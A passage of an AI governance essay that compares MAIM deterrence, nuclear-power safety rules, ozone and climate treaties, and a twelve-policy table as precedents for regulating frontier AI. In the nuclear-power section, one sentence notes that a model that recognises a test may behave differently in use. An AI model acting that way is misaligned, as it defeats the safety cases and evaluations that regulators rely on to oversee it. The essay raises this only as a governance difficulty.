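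Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND made this objection without algebra. A state ends up without a project whether it gives the project up or its rivals wreck it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if a determined state kept going. They argue that rivals could slow the project down, force the state to spend money on protection, and push it away from the most dangerous methods, above all letting AI develop its successors without human involvement. But MAIM would then be a plan for nuclear powers to sabotage each other repeatedly.

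The plan also requires each side to know what the other is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says it is stable only if each side has enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that the United States or China would have enough visibility. Spies can count chips and data centres, but they could miss a better algorithm, which may matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. Progress may also come too quickly, or in too many laboratories, for spies to follow. Spying that is good enough to track a rival's work is also good enough to steal it, which could speed up the race.

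Mistakes would be common even with good spies. Suppose a rival makes a real bid for superintelligence in one year out of ten. If spies detect 90 per cent of real bids and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years, half of all alarms will be false. A government that acted on every alarm would often attack an ordinary data centre, but waiting for better evidence might take too long.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford rejects the scheme. He and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks such research might succeed within days or weeks, before anyone could respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. The whole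 proposal depends heavily on how long it would take. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a treaty whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre similarly assumes that somebody will notice dangerous progress while there is still time to interrupt it.

Sabotage may also become harder if companies protect their systems well against cyberattacks. *Against racing to AGI* warns that the threat of sabotage would then rest on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

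Past attempts to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons are not very encouraging. The Allies sabotaged Germany's bomb project, but they were already at war with Germany. The United States and Israel attacked Iran's programme with a computer worm, and Iran kept enriching uranium. American cyberattacks did not stop North Korea from building weapons. The United States held back against a rival great power in peacetime. Between 1945 and 1949, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount, several American generals favoured using force to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted Washington to threaten war. President Truman did not attack, although no other country had nuclear weapons. A president considering a strike on Chinese data centres would face a country with hundreds of nuclear weapons.

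Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments may consider sabotage whether or not anybody proposes a doctrine for it. Some of their suggestions are therefore worth adopting on their own, particularly regular talks about which projects each side would find intolerable and ways to verify what a data centre is doing.

### Nuclear power stations

Nuclear power is a different precedent from nuclear weapons because its regulators expect companies to keep running reactors and try to make sure they do so safely. Hatz finds that researchers who study domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic about adapting them to AI.

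Before a company can run a reactor, it has to convince the regulator that the reactor is safe. Engineers estimate how often each part will fail and combine the estimates. If a pipe breaks once in a thousand years and the emergency cooling fails one time in a thousand, both should happen about once in a million years. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators.

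Wasil and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, would give AI developers a similar duty to show that they keep certain risks below agreed limits. To impose this duty, a regulator needs only the legal power to say no, which governments can create. The calculations are harder to carry over because they depend on known ways to fail and decades of records about pumps and valves. Nobody has such records for a new AI model, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. A regulator would therefore have to rely heavily on judgement. It would also have to decide what to do if no developer could make a convincing case, since a strict rule would then amount to a ban on new models.

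Incident reporting became much more important in the nuclear industry after a warning failed to reach the operators who needed it. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They realised their mistake before the core was damaged. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operators made the same mistake and about half the core melted. The industry then set up an institute to share lessons from incidents like these.

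Electricity companies had good reasons to cooperate, because they seldom competed for the same customers and an accident at one plant turned the public against all of them. AI developers compete directly, and a full report might reveal how a model works. A regulator could keep those details confidential while passing on the warning. Ortega, another researcher in the review by Hatz, suggests that developers decide in advance which events they must report, so that it would be harder to make excuses for leaving out an embarrassing one. New York and California already require reporting by law.

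Liability rules for reactors began as a way to get them built. In 1957 American insurers would cover only $60 million of damage from an accident, while a government study estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage alone. Congress made operators buy insurance, promised to add up to $500 million of public money, and capped liability at the sum of the two. Victims of the worst accident would have received about 8 cents for each dollar of damage. Under a later change to the law, all reactor owners have to contribute to the compensation after a serious accident at any one plant.

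Hatz cites Trout's work on using nuclear liability as a precedent for AI catastrophes. The case for capping liability is poor, because Congress offered the cap to companies that would not otherwise have built reactors, whereas AI companies are investing enormous sums without one. A cap would only weaken their reason to be careful. Shared liability is more promising, because if every frontier developer had to help pay for a disaster that one of them caused, each would have a reason to watch the others, though no fund would help if the harm were beyond compensation. The responsible company is easy to identify when it runs the model itself, but there may be nobody to hold responsible for a modified copy of an open-weight model.

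All these rules transfer more easily than arms control because one government can impose them on companies under its jurisdiction. It does not need a rival's consent, and its inspectors have a legal right to enter. The inspectors also don't have to distinguish military models from civilian ones, since the company has to manage the risks of both. The rules don't require anyone to keep the technology scarce, either.

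The rules could put companies that follow them at a disadvantage, a problem familiar from arms control. An American electricity company could usually pass the expense of safety on to its customers, with a state commission's approval, and no foreign reactor could take its market. An AI developer that spent months preparing a safety case might lose customers to a competitor that did not. The rules are therefore most likely to last if they apply to every company that sells in a large market, wherever it trained its model. Even then, they would not bind a foreign developer that doesn't need that market.

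### Two climate precedents

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs and could develop substitutes. Members also had to stop buying CFCs from countries that stayed out, so each large market that joined made it more costly for the rest to refuse.

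Frontier AI also has few producers, and chip exporters could impose a similar trade penalty. There may be a harmless substitute for a model with a specific dangerous ability, though not for general capability, since almost every customer can make do with a model that refuses to help design a pathogen. The protocol is therefore a much better precedent for a rule on AI help with biological weapons than for a limit on how capable AI may become.

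The Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening its rules may be as useful a precedent for AI as the rules themselves. Members can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers without negotiating and ratifying a new agreement. A treaty that set a compute threshold for AI would need a similar procedure, because better training methods would soon make the original threshold obsolete.

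Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until 2016. An AI agreement could have a similar side effect if it limited one stage of training and companies shifted their effort to a more dangerous one.

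The Paris Agreement of 2015 has almost every country as a member but requires less of them. Each government chooses its own target, reports on its progress and makes a new pledge every five years. Cihon and colleagues explain that negotiators chose this "pledge and review" design with few legal obligations so that an American president could join without Senate approval. They treat it as an example of a general trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. Even so, the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026.

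Voluntary pledges have some value for climate change because every emissions cut helps and governments can compare pledges in tonnes. They work poorly against AI's gravest risks because pledges from careful developers do little to stop a careless one from causing harm.

A smaller or narrower agreement could require more of its members. Cihon and colleagues mention a proposal to divide the rules for military AI into separate treaties, such as one on testing standards for autonomous weapons, so that powerful countries that refused the full package could still join some of them. A few willing companies could also start sharing alerts about serious incidents, because a warning about a dangerous flaw helps whoever receives it, even if half the industry doesn't take part.

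Chesterman doubts that governments will go much further without a crisis. The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, and the IAEA followed Hiroshima. He contrasts climate change, a slow problem on which scientists largely agree, with AI, a fast one on which they do not. The ozone treaty is a partial exception, since governments acted within about two years of learning about the hole over Antarctica, before it had done much visible harm. They already had a framework agreement and a draft to work from, and governments could prepare the same for AI.

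### Twelve policies compared

The Baruch Plan and wartime secrecy failed, so the second column lists what each would have needed to succeed. Product testing comes from electricity and vulnerability disclosure from computing.

| Policy | Enabling condition | Fit with AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| International ownership (Baruch Plan) | Little industry to take over, and rivals willing to open up | Poor: a vast private industry exists | Does not carry over |
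| Wartime secrecy | A lead that outlasts the leaks | Poor: ideas spread within months | Useful as a warning |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty bargain | Suppliers control something others want | Partial: good for chips, weaker for models | Could carry over if chips are the reward |
| IAEA inspections | A scarce, measurable material | Partial: large training runs, not copies | Could carry over if the United States and China agree |
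| Mutual deterrence | Certain ability to retaliate | Poor: the AI version depends on striking first | Does not carry over |
| Duty to demonstrate safety | Legal power to refuse, and known ways to fail | Partial: the first is possible, the second is missing | The duty carries over, but not the calculations |
| Incident reporting | Operators benefit from sharing lessons | Fairly good, though developers compete | Carries over with confidentiality |
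| Liability cap and compulsory insurance | An identifiable operator and harm that money can repair | Good for ordinary harms from hosted models | Insurance and shared liability carry over, but not the cap |
| Montreal Protocol | Few producers, substitutes and trade penalties | Partial: substitutes only for narrow capabilities | Carries over for narrow dangers |
| Paris Agreement pledges | Each contribution helps, and a common unit exists | Poor for the gravest risks | Regular reporting carries over, but voluntary targets do not |
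| Electrical product testing | The product sold matches the one tested | Poor once someone changes the model | Carries over only with repeated testing |
| Vulnerability disclosure | The maker can fix the flaw before others exploit it | Good for hosted models, poor for open weights | Carries over for hosted models |

A regulator could require new tests whenever a company significantly changes a model that it runs itself, but could not enforce this whenever someone fine-tunes a downloaded copy. Reporting a flaw to the developer is also less useful once a model has been downloaded, because the developer cannot fix the copies already in use. A researcher who finds a flaw in an open-weight model may therefore do more good by warning the people attackers could use it against.
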